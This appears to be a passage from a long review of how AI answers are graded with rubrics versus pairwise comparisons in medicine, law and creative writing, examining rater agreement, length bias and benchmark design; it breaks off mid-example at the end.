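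The two versions often received the same score, on HealthBench and on two later medical benchmarks. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no discernible difference to the score. Two reviewers, drawn from doctors, medical students and other clinical staff, had assessed each of 117 altered answers. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the answers, so some of the errors were debatable, but many clearly weren't trivial.

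Rubrics did best when they named the facts to check. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that concerned specific facts, and the share of the hardest pairs that tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer needs, but not every false statement that a model might add. A broad criterion against factual errors covers them all in principle, but two clinicians often disagree about it. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking answers against retrieved medical sources, which caught some of the missed errors but also flagged some of the original answers.

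*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) looked for flaws in the criteria themselves. It studied HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench with 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 physician-written criteria, and MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 expert-written criteria. Language models flagged a large share of the HealthBench Professional criteria as too rigid or as combining several requirements, but they disagreed so much about which ones (kappa between 0.08 and 0.30) that these counts are weak evidence.

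Dixit and Hosseini's experiment on combined criteria is stronger. If a criterion awards 6 points for "at least one of" three things, an answer with one of them gets all 6. They split such criteria into equal parts, so the same answer gets 2, and had the same model grade the same answers again. Scores on the affected HealthBench Professional conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting criteria that required "all of" several things raised scores, as expected. When they split every combined criterion and used the same grader for all models, the average score changed by less than 3 points and the ranking of six models stayed the same.

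A change in the score doesn't show that the original was wrong, as Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge. For the patient on warfarin, a reply that lists one safe painkiller is as good as a reply that lists three. Physicians would have to say which criteria they meant as alternatives. The experiment does show that an absolute score, such as 60%, depends partly on how the rubric's writers grouped their sentences, while comparisons between models are more robust.

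### Where the criteria get their authority

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without giving reasons or citing medical evidence. A reader who doubts a criterion cannot tell whether it comes from a clinical trial or from one physician's habits. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) addresses this by linking each medical criterion to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. Each link records details such as the document's version and the patients it applies to, so someone can find the criteria that need revision when a guideline changes.

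Physicians' criteria seem to stay close to guidelines even without citing them. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the HealthBench Professional criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar authority. They contrast this with large studies in which care followed guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. They suspect that physicians asked to grade in the abstract rely on official documents instead of their own experience. However, the two percentages measure different things, and some departures from guidelines are bad care.

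### Physicians revising a draft

To save physicians' time, MedRealMM gave them draft rubrics to correct. The benchmark has 5,620 cases from JD Health, a Chinese company that runs an online hospital and employs many of the paper's authors. Each case stops at a point where the physician had to exercise clinical judgment, and includes the photographs or test reports that the patient uploaded. A language model drafted a rubric from the case and the physician's actual reply, with criteria weighted from −20 to 20. Physicians then noted what was missing, wrong or badly weighted, and another model revised the rubric. After three rounds, each rubric had 3 to 19 criteria.

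For a patient with athlete's foot, the draft rubric had a single criterion, worth 8 points, that required the reply to say treatment should generally continue for two to four weeks after the symptoms disappear and to give advice on daily care, such as keeping the feet dry. The physician corrected the duration to two to four weeks of treatment in total, plus one or two more after the symptoms disappear, and asked for the criterion to be split. The revised rubric gives 5 points for the duration and 3 for the daily care. The correction matters more than the split, because the draft would have rewarded inaccurate advice.

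There is some evidence that leaving physicians out makes rubrics too easy. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, 22 models scored 17.9 points higher on average with AI-generated rubrics than with human-curated ones, and the best reached 95.2%. The ranking hardly changed, with 18 models moving by at most one place. An AI-generated rubric might therefore be adequate for choosing between models, but it would overstate how good they are.

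On the MedRealMM rubrics, the physicians' original replies scored higher than all 19 models. Two Claude models met more positive criteria than the physicians but also triggered more negative ones, which cover faults such as unsupported diagnoses and unsafe advice. The comparison may favour the physicians slightly, because each rubric began from the physician's own reply and includes the length limit the platform already imposed on physicians. Zhou and colleagues say the revisions removed criteria too closely tied to the original reply.

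The physicians had also been working quickly, on a platform with an expected reply time of about 20 seconds. On a sample of 200 cases, other physicians with ample time and access to reference works scored 60.1, compared with 50.3 for the original replies and 50.7 for the best model. Whether a model outperforms physicians can therefore depend on how much time the physicians had.

### Rubric scores and patients' outcomes

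Medicine has been misled before by measurements that stand in for what patients care about. Kaul and Khurshid recall that screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer proved less worthwhile in randomised trials than expected, because finding more tumours does not necessarily prevent more deaths. They argue that AI researchers are repeating this mistake by treating clinicians' opinions and guidelines as the truth about treatment.

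To see how common this is, they examined the 789 evaluations that nominally concerned treatment in a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. In 702 of these, the standard was a guideline or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real patients' outcomes. This count doesn't cover trials of chatbots in actual use, but it means that researchers have very few benchmarks for checking whether a better rubric score goes with better treatment. The MedRealMM cases come from real patients, but their scores also depend on what physicians thought a reply should contain, not on whether the patients recovered.

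A published case shows how guideline-based advice could differ from what a patient needs. An 87-year-old woman with heart disease had swollen feet, and her physician recognised the swelling as a side effect of diltiazem, one of her drugs. A second drug, which she took for the swelling, was worsening her low potassium. He stopped the diltiazem and reduced the second drug, and her condition improved. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI assistant for physicians that relies on guidelines, it recommended increasing the dose of the second drug and adding two more drugs. A rubric based on the same guidelines could well have rewarded that answer. A single case can't show how often this happens, and this one was probably published because it was unusual.

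Kaul and Khurshid propose testing models on the results of completed randomised trials, where researchers know which treatment worked better. This would suit questions about the effects of treatments, but it could not grade a whole reply to a worried patient. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people should judge qualities such as empathy. Outcomes are also a slow way to detect rare harms. Many people who take ibuprofen with warfarin for a few days will not have a serious bleed, so a trial comparing two chatbots on bleeding would need very many patients. A physician can see within a minute that a reply lacks the warning about taking the two drugs together.

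## Law: disagreement among graders, and rubrics against comparisons

A typical law school exam describes a dispute and asks the student to apply the law to it in several pages of prose. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews the research on grading such answers, by people or by software. He cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability, measured as an intraclass correlation, was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the mean of all 17.

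These figures are compatible. If graders' errors are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability R of the mean of k graders from the reliability r of one:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 17, R is 0.96. With two professors it would be 0.73, and it would take seven to get past 0.90, more than any law school could assign to every exam. Averaging also does not remove biases that the graders share. Other studies in Nagl's review found that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, so a panel could agree almost perfectly and still partly reward long answers.

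In a German study, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. This gap overstates ordinary disagreement because each script had so many graders. If the grades are roughly bell-shaped, two correctors picked at random would differ by about 2 points, which could still easily decide whether a student passes. The correctors all had the same model solution, but they had no point scheme listing how much each step of the expected solution is worth.

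In another German mock exam, the spread between correctors was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. The two figures come from separate groups of correctors, so differences between the groups may explain part of the 44% drop. But a drop fits the older research on essay grading, since a scheme sets in advance how much each merit counts. Graders who share a scheme still differ in severity and in how they read the same criterion, and a British project found that shared criteria did not make law marking consistent unless the markers also met to compare their marks.

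Practising lawyers agree moderately well when the criteria are narrow. Nagl reports a kappa of 0.64 for two attorneys who applied yes-or-no items to answers about legal research, close to the 0.589 for PRBench's finance and law experts. Agreement seems to depend heavily on whether the grading rules cover the point at issue. Three Thai bar examiners who graded 15 essays had an alpha of 0.36 (alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement), but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit.

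### Solutions that leave the expected path

Some disagreement about legal answers is legitimate, because a legal question can have more than one defensible answer. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that examiners must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, with weighty reasons. The candidate can still lose points for arguing it badly. A rubric based on a single model solution can easily violate this rule, because it lists only the steps of that solution.

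Nagl works through a case in which one step decides whether the next arises at all. The same situation could arise in the memo about the software firm that wants to enforce a two-year non-compete clause against an engineer it laid off. Suppose the rubric gives 4 points for deciding whether the clause still binds someone the firm dismissed (step A), which the courts have not settled, and 6 points for deciding whether a court would enforce the full two years (step B). One candidate argues convincingly that the layoff frees the engineer, and so has no reason to discuss the two years. Another argues that the clause survives, and goes on to step B with a small gap in the analysis.

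| Candidate's answer | Step A | Step B | Out of ten | Out of the points that arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layoff ends the clause | 4 of 4 | does not arise | 40% | 100% |
| The clause survives | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 90% | 90% |

Scored out of ten, the first candidate gets 40% for a flawless and legally defensible answer. Rescaling the total to four gives that candidate full marks, but ranks the shorter answer above one that took more than twice as much work and had more room for error. It would also reward students for choosing whichever answer ends the analysis soonest.

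The examiner could instead write a separate path for candidates who say that the clause has ended, with 6 points for the questions that then become important, such as whether trade-secret law still protects the firm. These points should reward equal performance, not equal length, and the examiner has to decide what counts as equal. Alternatively, the task could require candidates to discuss step B anyway, in case a court disagrees with them about step A. In German exams this is called a *Hilfsgutachten* (auxiliary opinion), and the firm's lawyer would probably want one too. Both solutions have to be ready before grading starts, and a candidate may still take a path that nobody foresaw, in which case Nagl would send the answer to the examiner.

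Now suppose the highest court has clearly ruled that a layoff makes no difference. The candidate who stops after step A has made a mistake, and if step B also earns zero, the candidate can lose all ten points for that one mistake. German courts forbid examiners to count an error twice. They distinguish a new error from a follow-on error, where the reasoning is wrong only because of an earlier decision. The grader should therefore judge later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, though the examiner still chooses how heavily to weigh the original mistake. A third candidate might have forgotten step B. On a list of yes-or-no items, all three answers get "not met" for step B, because no other verdict is available for a missing step. Nagl proposes recording "not applicable" separately, along with the reason. He found no study that tested an automatic grader on alternative solutions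 or follow-on errors.

A cardinal error is one so serious that the answer should fail whatever else it contains. In a Polish study, an examining committee graded three AI-written draft judgments from the exam for the board that hears public procurement appeals. It failed all three for cardinal errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. The sample is very small, and the result doesn't show whether the criteria omitted the cardinal errors or the LLM judge missed them. A rule that gives any answer with a cardinal error a score of zero could help, but the rubric's author would have to define those errors beforehand, and examiners disagree about which errors should count.

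### How two Chinese benchmarks write legal criteria

The two largest public sets of legal rubrics that follow this pattern are Chinese. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 850 questions with about 12,500 rubric items. The questions cover 13 kinds of legal situation and three kinds of work: advising a member of the public, analysing a case, and drafting a legal document. The researchers adapted them from actual cases and deliberately kept the vagueness, emotion and missing facts of real clients' accounts. For example, a client may say someone "defrauded" him when the facts don't amount to criminal fraud.

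In the consultation tasks, each rubric item names a decisive fact that the client left out and the model should ask about. Graders therefore don't have to guess the missing facts. Such guessing is a likely source of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians.

The experts first agreed on a framework for each type of task, then wrote criteria for each case. The framework for case analysis has four parts: statutes, facts, reasoning and conclusion. Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a case about a couple who divorced, kept living together, and then disputed a lottery win. One answer received 76.5 points out of 80 from a grader without a rubric, and 49 from a grader with one. They say that grading with the rubric revealed flawed reasoning in an answer that looked right on the surface.

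The score breakdown only partly supports this. The answer received full marks for its conclusion and 24 of 30 for its analysis, but only 10 of 20 for the facts and 5 of 20 for the statutes, which together account for 25 of the 31 points it lost. One deduction was for not explaining that the couple had divorced to qualify to buy a home. The answer's case summary mentions only that they agreed to divorce. These omissions may matter to a client, but they are not the same as bad reasoning, and a different expert could reasonably have made the statutes worth 5 points instead of 20.

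Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, object that many PLawBench rubric items combine several requirements, which makes them harder to apply. Their benchmark has 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for 649 questions, 473 from real consultations and 176 in the style of the Chinese judicial exam. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and they score answers with the same formula as HealthBench and PRBench. Consultation questions have about 22 criteria on average, and exam questions about 10. Roughly two thirds of the criteria concern legal accuracy or reasoning, and the rest cover completeness, clarity, following the request, and safety.

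Before writing these, the experts agreed on eight standards for recurring situations, such as an urgent deadline, an unspecified jurisdiction, or a client who wants help with something illegal. Three experts then worked on each question in separate rounds. To find bad rubrics, the researchers had three models of very different sizes from the same family answer every question, and flagged a rubric if a smaller model clearly beat a larger one or if the scores were all alike. An AI tool suggested repairs, legal experts reviewed them, and the researchers dropped questions that still did not separate the models. This check probably caught many vague criteria, but it assumes that the larger model gives the better answer to every question. It also tends to remove questions on which the models really are equally good.

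One of their examples shows how easily a careful rubric can count an error twice. Three creditors have a claim on the same car: B holds a registered mortgage, C holds a later pledge, and D is a repairer who is keeping the car until the bill is paid. The correct order of payment is D, B, C. An answer with this order earned 8 points for putting the repairer first, 8 for putting the mortgage before the pledge, and 10 for stating the whole order. It earned nothing for the items that required particular articles of the Civil Code. If it had put C ahead of B, that one mistake would have lost it 18 of its 26 points, 8 for the mistake itself and 10 for the wrong final order, and might also have triggered a penalty for reversing the order.

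The rules that most rubric writers follow make dependent criteria hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues require each criterion to be self-contained, so that a grader can apply it without looking at the others. This makes grading simpler and more consistent, but a grader can only recognise a follow-on error by comparing one step with another. A conditional criterion, such as "states an order of payment that follows from the answer's own findings on priority", would be fairer but harder to apply.

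Some criteria also award points for a conclusion alone. In one exam question, a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong address, and the resident opens it, thinking it is his, and later refuses to return it. The rubric gives 7 points for stating that the resident did not commit fraud, separately from the points for explaining why. This does little harm where the law is clear. But one consultation rubric gives 6 points for concluding that a plaintiff is fairly unlikely to win a claim over money he gave to a friend, a prediction competent lawyers could disagree with. Crediting the argument instead would let lawyers with either view earn the points.

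### Attorneys comparing and attorneys scoring

All of these difficulties come from having to write down what a good answer contains. Pairwise comparison avoids this by asking a lawyer which of two answers is better. It is hard to tell which method works better, because there is no independent measure of legal quality. Using rubric scores or lawyers' preferences as the standard would automatically favor the method that produced them. Court outcomes are little help, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

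Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to get around this by deliberately producing answers of different quality. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection by the legal AI company Harvey, with rubrics that legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed. The tasks included revising an indemnification clause, preparing questions for jurors, and drafting a checklist for a share purchase. The researchers instructed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment, and nuance. An attorney with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers. The researchers rejected some methods that produced more obvious differences, to avoid making the comparisons trivial.

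The 51 attorneys who graded the answers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, an attorney saw one answer at each of the three levels, without the labels. The attorney either scored all three answers with the rubric or compared all three pairs, then switched methods for the next task. The researchers collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, and checked how often each method recovered the intended order.

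| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of individual judgments that put the higher level first, with tied rubric scores counted as half. The difference of 12.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.7 to 18.6. Comparisons also had a higher win rate than rubrics in both litigation and transactional work, and with each of the eight language models that the researchers used as graders in place of the attorneys.

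Both methods needed three judgments to rank three answers, so comparisons did save time here. With more answers, the saving would shrink and then reverse. At the median rates, scoring ten answers with a rubric would take about 47 minutes, while comparing all 45 pairs would take about 86. In practice, researchers can compare a subset of the pairs and estimate the rest with a statistical model, though this loses some precision.

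### Why the two measures differ so much

Comparisons look nearly perfect and rubrics nearly useless when measured by rank correlation, but comparisons are only moderately better by win rate. Yang and colleagues explain that the win rate describes a single judgment, while the rank correlation describes the result of pooling many. To calculate the correlation, they combined all the attorneys' judgments on a task into one ranking, using the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences and average scores for rubrics, and then compared that ranking with the intended order.

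Each attorney has only a modest tendency to choose the higher level, but pooling their preferences gives a fairly reliable result. Each pair of levels on a task received 17 preferences on average. If each attorney independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. In the actual pooled comparisons, "good" ranked above "intermediate" in 93% of tasks, "excellent" above "good" in 83%, and "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97%.

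The same calculation with a 54.2% chance gives a correct majority only 64% of the time. The pooled rubric scores did slightly worse, giving the right order in 53% to 60% of tasks. Small differences in individual accuracy around 50% therefore become large after pooling.

The rank correlation also exaggerates agreement because each ranking has only three levels. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.908 would result if five or six of the 30 tasks had one such swap and the rest were perfect.

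Adding more attorneys will bring pooled preferences closer to the intended order, as long as attorneys lean toward that order on average. It won't correct pooled rubric scores if the rubric rewards something else, because those scores will approach whatever the rubric rewards.

Individual preferences were noisy. Two attorneys who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the answers. If each attorney independently favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, two of them would agree about 56% of the time, so there is little evidence that the attorneys shared a view of individual tasks beyond a general lean towards the higher level. One lawyer's comparison of two memos would be far less reliable than the correlation of 0.908 suggests.

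### Length and the fit of the rubrics

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer intended to be better was also the longer one, and "excellent" answers were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A grader who always picked the longer answer would have chosen the intended answer more often than any attorney in the study.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the attorneys to repeat 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. The researchers kept the "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about the same margin. If the original answers had 1,000 and 500 words, for example, the weaker one now had about 1,500. The attorneys preferred the "excellent" answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% after it.

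The researchers split the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q, on the assumption that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts:

- Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, and an "excellent" answer of equal length would win about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 57% for the share of the advantage not due to length.

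This doesn't mean that two thirds of the attorneys' preference was bias. A longer memo may deal with an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and the rewritten answers may have gained useful analysis along with the extra words. Still, 57% is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics in the full study. The attorneys did not rescore the lengthened answers with rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of comparisons over rubrics would remain if length were equal.

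Attorneys with 20 or more years in practice chose the answer with the higher intended level only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or fewer. The groups had only seven and three attorneys, respectively, so the difference could be noise. If it held up, it would suggest either that senior lawyers are less impressed by length or that the "excellent" answers weren't always better.

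A simpler explanation for the rubrics' poor results may be that they measured something other than what the prompts changed. When the researchers compared scores on individual positive criteria across levels, about three quarters were tied. An "excellent" answer scored higher than a "good" one on 13.3% of the criteria and lower on 11.1%. All the answers came from the same strong model, so even an "intermediate" one probably contained most of the facts that a rubric asked for. Some rubrics also had only two or three criteria, which makes it hard to separate three answers. Penalties did not cause the poor results, because removing them hardly changed the ranking from the attorneys' scores.

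In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the prompts, mostly completeness, so nuance and judgment presumably had little effect on the scores. This could be a fault of these particular rubrics or a general weakness of writing criteria in advance, since a lawyer may recognise a persuasive argument without being able to list what makes it persuasive. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the researchers have published the answers, so someone could test the first by writing better rubrics for them.

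Nagl, who develops rubric-based graders, raises a related objection. The prompts moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas real answers tend to differ in which issues they cover, which is what a rubric records. A fairer test would compare a memo that cites the right precedent but reads badly with a fluent one that misses it. Yang and colleagues tried uneven mixtures of the six qualities and found a similar advantage for comparisons, but only with a language model as the grader.

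### Reasons and records

Even if comparisons rank legal answers better, a ranking is often not enough. A student who fails an exam wants to know why, and German law requires examiners to give her the essential reasons for the grade and to reconsider it if she raises a substantiated objection. If she learns only that sixty percent of graders preferred the other script, she has no reasons to object to. With a rubric, she can point to a paragraph that the grader overlooked or argue that a criterion misstates the law.

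A comparison also provides no fixed standard. The best of thirty poor memos will rank first, and the same memo may rank last in a stronger group. This hardly matters to a developer who wants to know which of two models is better. But a law firm deciding whether a model's work is good enough to use needs a threshold. The developer will eventually need one too, and will also need some indication of what to improve. Yang and colleagues accept that rubrics may be worth keeping for this kind of diagnosis.

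These advantages make a grade easier to check, but they don't make it correct. A rubric that gives citations 15 points too many will do so consistently, though its author can find the mistake by reading the rubric. If graders share a preference for long memos, a list of their choices won't reveal it without an experiment like the one with reversed lengths.

Graders can also use both methods together. When a language model graded four American law exams, comparing pairs of answers using the professor's rubric tracked the professor's grades about as well as scoring each answer separately. Yang and colleagues suggest giving attorneys the rubric as a guide while they compare. Nagl suggests keeping the rubric but reserving a small share of the points, perhaps a tenth, for things like an unforeseen but sound solution, provided the grader writes down the reason. For the non-compete memo, an unexpected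 argument could then earn about a point instead of zero, though an original argument might deserve much more.

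## Creative writing: judging quality when readers differ

A lawyer who disputes a grade can point to a statute or precedent that the grader overlooked. Readers of fiction overlook things too, but many of their disagreements would remain even if they had all read perfectly. Suppose two editors grade a story in which a lighthouse keeper recognises his mother's handwriting on an envelope. If one editor skims past that line and calls the ending arbitrary, she will probably raise her grade when a colleague points it out, because she made an error by her own standards. But if both notice the handwriting, and one finds the coincidence moving while the other finds it sentimental, rereading won't make their grades agree, because they want different things from a story.

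Researchers can reduce grading errors by giving readers more time or averaging more readers' grades. But if readers differ in taste, the average may not match any reader's opinion. A story that half the readers rate 5 and half rate 1 has the same average as a story that everyone rates 3. Researchers can't tell error from taste with a single round of grades. They could ask the same readers to grade the story again later, show them each other's reasons, or check whether they differ in the same way on other stories. Diederich and colleagues used roughly this last method on student essays and found five schools of thought among the readers.

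### Expert panels without criteria

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed measuring creativity without defining it. Under her Consensual Assessment Technique, a work is "creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", and appropriate observers are people who know the field. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reviews how researchers have used the technique, which many of them consider the gold standard.

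Researchers collect works that people made for the same or a similar task and ask experts to rate how creative each one is compared with the rest. Each expert sees the works in a different random order and rates them alone, without training, discussion or written criteria. If the experts agree well enough, usually 0.70 or more on a measure such as Cronbach's alpha, each work's average rating becomes its creativity score. When researchers use a task for the first time, the experts should also rate qualities such as technical skill, so that the researchers can check whether the creativity ratings just measure general quality.

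Using editors' ratings avoids much of the difficulty of writing a rubric, because editors don't have to state their criteria and can reward even irrelevant details, such as the handwriting on the envelope. But like the attorneys' comparisons of legal answers, the ratings provide no fixed standard and no reasons.

The agreement figures are also easy to misread, because alpha measures the reliability of the whole panel's average score. For *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 205 students each had ten minutes to write a science-fiction haiku, and ten published poets rated the results. The poets' alpha was 0.83, so their average score was fairly stable. But by the formula that links a panel's reliability to that of one grader, a single poet's ratings had a reliability of only about 0.33, which makes one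 poet's rating a weak guide to another's. The 0.33 figure is close to the median correlation of 0.31 between the readers of student essays in 1961.

Even expert panels sometimes fail to agree. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five expert judges rated haiku by undergraduates, and the intraclass correlation for their combined ratings was below 0.20. This version of the statistic counts it as disagreement when one judge is consistently harsher than another, which may explain part of the result. The researchers left the ratings out of their analysis. That was correct under Amabile's rules, but excluding such ratings probably means that published findings come disproportionately from panels that happened to agree.

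### Poets and students

Kaufman and colleagues also asked 106 students who had not written any of the poems to rate them. The students' alpha was 0.94, higher than the poets', but only because there were so many students; a panel of ten would have reached about 0.58.

The average ratings of the two groups correlated at just 0.22. Random error can explain very little of this gap, because both averages were fairly reliable. The standard correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

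0.22 / √(0.83 × 0.94) ≈ 0.25

So poets and students would have ranked the poems very differently even if each group had been large enough to remove random error.

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that students can't simply replace experts. This is clearly true if the goal is to predict what poets think. It is less clear that the students were wrong about the poems, since Amabile's technique makes experts the authority by definition. The students may have missed something, such as an image that seemed fresh to them but poets had seen many times. Or they may have noticed everything the poets did and still preferred the funny poems. Showing them the poets' reasons and asking them to rate the poems again would help separate these explanations.

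Poetry may also be unusually hard to judge. In other studies that Cseh and Jeffries review, experts and novices agreed more on short stories than on poems, and gifted young writers agreed well with experts on both. For films, novices' ratings correlated very highly with those of professional critics, although the critics gave lower marks. The students who had seen the most films agreed most with the critics. Familiarity would explain this, because most people have seen hundreds of films and read few haiku. Lay readers might then be adequate judges of conventional short stories but less reliable on experimental fiction.

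### Fourteen yes-or-no questions

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) had experts judge stories using written questions. They started from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use to score people on fluency (how many ideas they have), flexibility (how varied the ideas are), originality and elaboration. Eight writers, teachers and students of writing proposed 126 ways to measure these qualities in fiction, and the researchers condensed them into 14 yes-or-no tests. Experts check, for example, whether the ending feels "natural and earned", whether the story avoids clichés, and whether it has a meaning beneath the surface. They write a short reason for each verdict, and a story's score is the number of tests it passes.

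Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of their plots, at similar lengths. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests, while the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. The models date from 2023, so this gap is now mostly of historical interest.

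Agreement between experts matters more here. Measured by kappa, it averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. The number of tests passed correlated at 0.69 between experts, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as evidence that the tests work best as a set.

However, the collection mixed celebrated authors with weak models, and experts could agree often just by responding to that difference. Consider the test for a meaning beneath the surface. The *New Yorker* stories passed it 89% of the time, and the three models' stories 3%, 11% and 6%. Suppose the experts shared no opinion about any individual story, and each said "yes" at random at these rates. Two experts would still agree on about 86% of the stories, compared with 60% by chance:

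κ = (0.86 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.65

The reported kappa was 0.66. Repeating this rough calculation for the other tests gives:

| Test | *New Yorker* pass rate | Models' pass rates | κ from authorship alone | κ reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning beneath the surface | 89% | 3–11% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Original theme | 75% | 0–19% | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Coherence | 92% | 22–56% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 85% | 9–30% | 0.40 | 0.41 |

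Experts did seem to agree on which individual stories had original themes. On average, though, differences between the four sources could account for nearly all of the agreement. There is therefore little evidence here that experts would agree on which of two *New Yorker* stories is better. Developers will need this harder kind of comparison as models improve.

Selecting the tests with the best agreement doesn't solve the problem. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a later benchmark, reuses only the tests that had a kappa of at least 0.4 and on which an LLM judge passed a statistical check. At most six of the 14 tests meet the kappa threshold. Coherence, pacing and character development are all excluded, although most readers would consider them important.

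### Trying to isolate taste

WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Correctness*, tests whether models can recognise good writing once obvious errors are removed. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers tried to match the texts in each pair for grammar, factual accuracy and length. The pairs cover eight genres, including fiction, poetry, advertising and practical documents such as product manuals.

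Two creative writing instructors outlined the tasks, a language model expanded the outlines into full prompts, and 20 models each wrote five texts per prompt. An automated filter then removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

The researchers recruited 11 annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, and gave them eight hours of training. They learned a rubric, practised on 50 examples with agreed scores, discussed their disagreements, and took a final test of how well they agreed. They then scored each text from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the text was creative and good enough to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, a 1 meant formulaic, and a 0 meant unusable. A pair entered the dataset if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no confounding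 factor, such as a large difference in length.

The researchers tested two types of reward model, along with general-purpose LLM judges. Sequence-based reward models read a text and output a score directly, while generative reward models write out their reasoning before choosing. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Grader | Number tested | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
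| Sequence-based reward models | 4 | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 56.8–81.8% | 50.3–73.3% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |

The sequence-based models averaged 52.7% and the LLM judges 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that standard reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors, and that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

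The evidence that reasoning helps is mixed. The headline figure of 81.8% comes from one generative model in English. Another 7-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 56.8%, so writing out reasons is not enough. LLM judges with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

The average for sequence-based models comes from only four models, one of which is specialized for mathematics. Two of the four have almost identical English results in every genre, which could be a copying error. Leaving out either one of that pair would raise the average by only about a point, so the poor overall result doesn't depend on them.

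The results for single genres are much weaker evidence. Accuracy on Chinese poetry ranged from 18.2% for one sequence-based model to 81.8% for another. But nearly all the scores in this category are multiples of one eleventh, so it seems to contain only 11 pairs. The two models probably got two and nine of them right.

The texts also differ more in length than the description suggests. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at about 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the difference. Annotators may have liked the length itself or what those writers did with it.

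### What the filter removes

Requiring two of three annotators to prefer the same text removes few pairs, because two will always agree unless someone scores a tie. The minimum gap in scores matters more, because it removes pairs of similar quality. Preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and rejected ones averaged 1.6, so a typical pair compares a text that the annotators thought good enough to publish with a predictable or formulaic one. The hardest cases, pairs of publishable stories that appeal to different readers, would rarely be included. The eight hours of training also push annotators towards one standard.

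The dataset therefore measures a shared idea of good writing more than taste. This makes the reward models' low scores more concerning, because the models failed on relatively clear cases. A high score also would not show that a model can judge writing that readers disagree about.

For a simple illustration, suppose readers split 90 to 10 on 40 pairs of stories and 55 to 45 on another 60. A model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a randomly chosen reader this often:

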